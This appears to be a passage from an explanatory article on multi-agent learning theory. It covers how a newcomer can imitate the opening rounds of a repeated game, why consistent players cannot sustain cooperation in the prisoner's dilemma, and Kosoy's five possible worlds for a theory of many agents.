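The newcomer can do better by first watching members play each other. It imitates them in the opening rounds until its average joint play with its partner is close to an efficient equilibrium. It then commits to a fixed strategy to which the partner's best response gives the partner about the same payoff as before. In the pub game, once imitation has brought the friends together at X, the newcomer keeps going to X. A consistent partner will keep joining it or find something better for itself.

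Imitating the opening takes far less data than imitating the whole game, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Even so, with two actions, two possible payoff tables and a ten-round opening, the paper's bound on the imitation error falls below 0.1 only with more than 200 billion recorded games. This is an upper bound on the error, so fewer games may be enough.

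These assumptions also exclude mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cooperates with a cooperator would, in hindsight, always have earned more by defecting. So two hagglers who settle on cooperation are not consistent in this sense. The result is relevant to games like the stag hunt and the pub game, where the efficient outcomes are equilibria of the stage game.

### Kosoy's five worlds

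Kosoy describes five forms that a theory of many agents might take, modelling the list on Russell Impagliazzo's five possible worlds of computational complexity.

| World | What is true there | Result that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nihiland | No coherent theory exists even for a single agent | A proof that the basic requirements on a rational agent conflict |
| Discordia | A theory exists for single agents but not for several, and even very capable agents often end up in wasteful conflicts | A proof that every reasonable learning rule leaves some pairs of its users in wasteful outcomes, however patient they are |
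| Linguistica | Agents fall into types, and only those of the same type have strong guarantees with each other | A convergence theorem for matching agents, with a proof that slightly different agents lose most of the benefit |
| Economica | One theory covers all agents, but it needs requirements that make sense only where there are several | Efficient algorithms that converge to haggling equilibria because their designers required it |
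| Harmonia | Requirements on single agents are enough to give strong guarantees in groups | A proof that convergence follows from a bound on each learner's own losses |

In her review of *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, Kosoy links Economica and Harmonia to these results about haggling. The other entries in the last column follow from her definitions. She considers Nihiland and Discordia quite unlikely and the other three plausible.

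She uses reflective oracles as an example of how Linguistica might come about, with each choice of oracle defining a type. The handshake populations also fit Linguistica, although their members could have chosen a convention that is easier for strangers to learn. Harmonia would need more than a bound on losses, because such a bound does not determine when each learner tests its hypotheses.

Kosoy also allows for worlds between Linguistica and Economica, where agents of different types do better than their maximin payoffs but worse than agents of the same type. She would count such a world as Economica if the guarantees weaken gradually as agents become less alike, as they do under Yudkowsky's rule. She would count it as Linguistica if even a slight difference destroys most of them. Researchers could check which pattern haggling follows by simulating pairs of agents whose priors differ by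 increasing amounts and recording how often they reach an efficient outcome.
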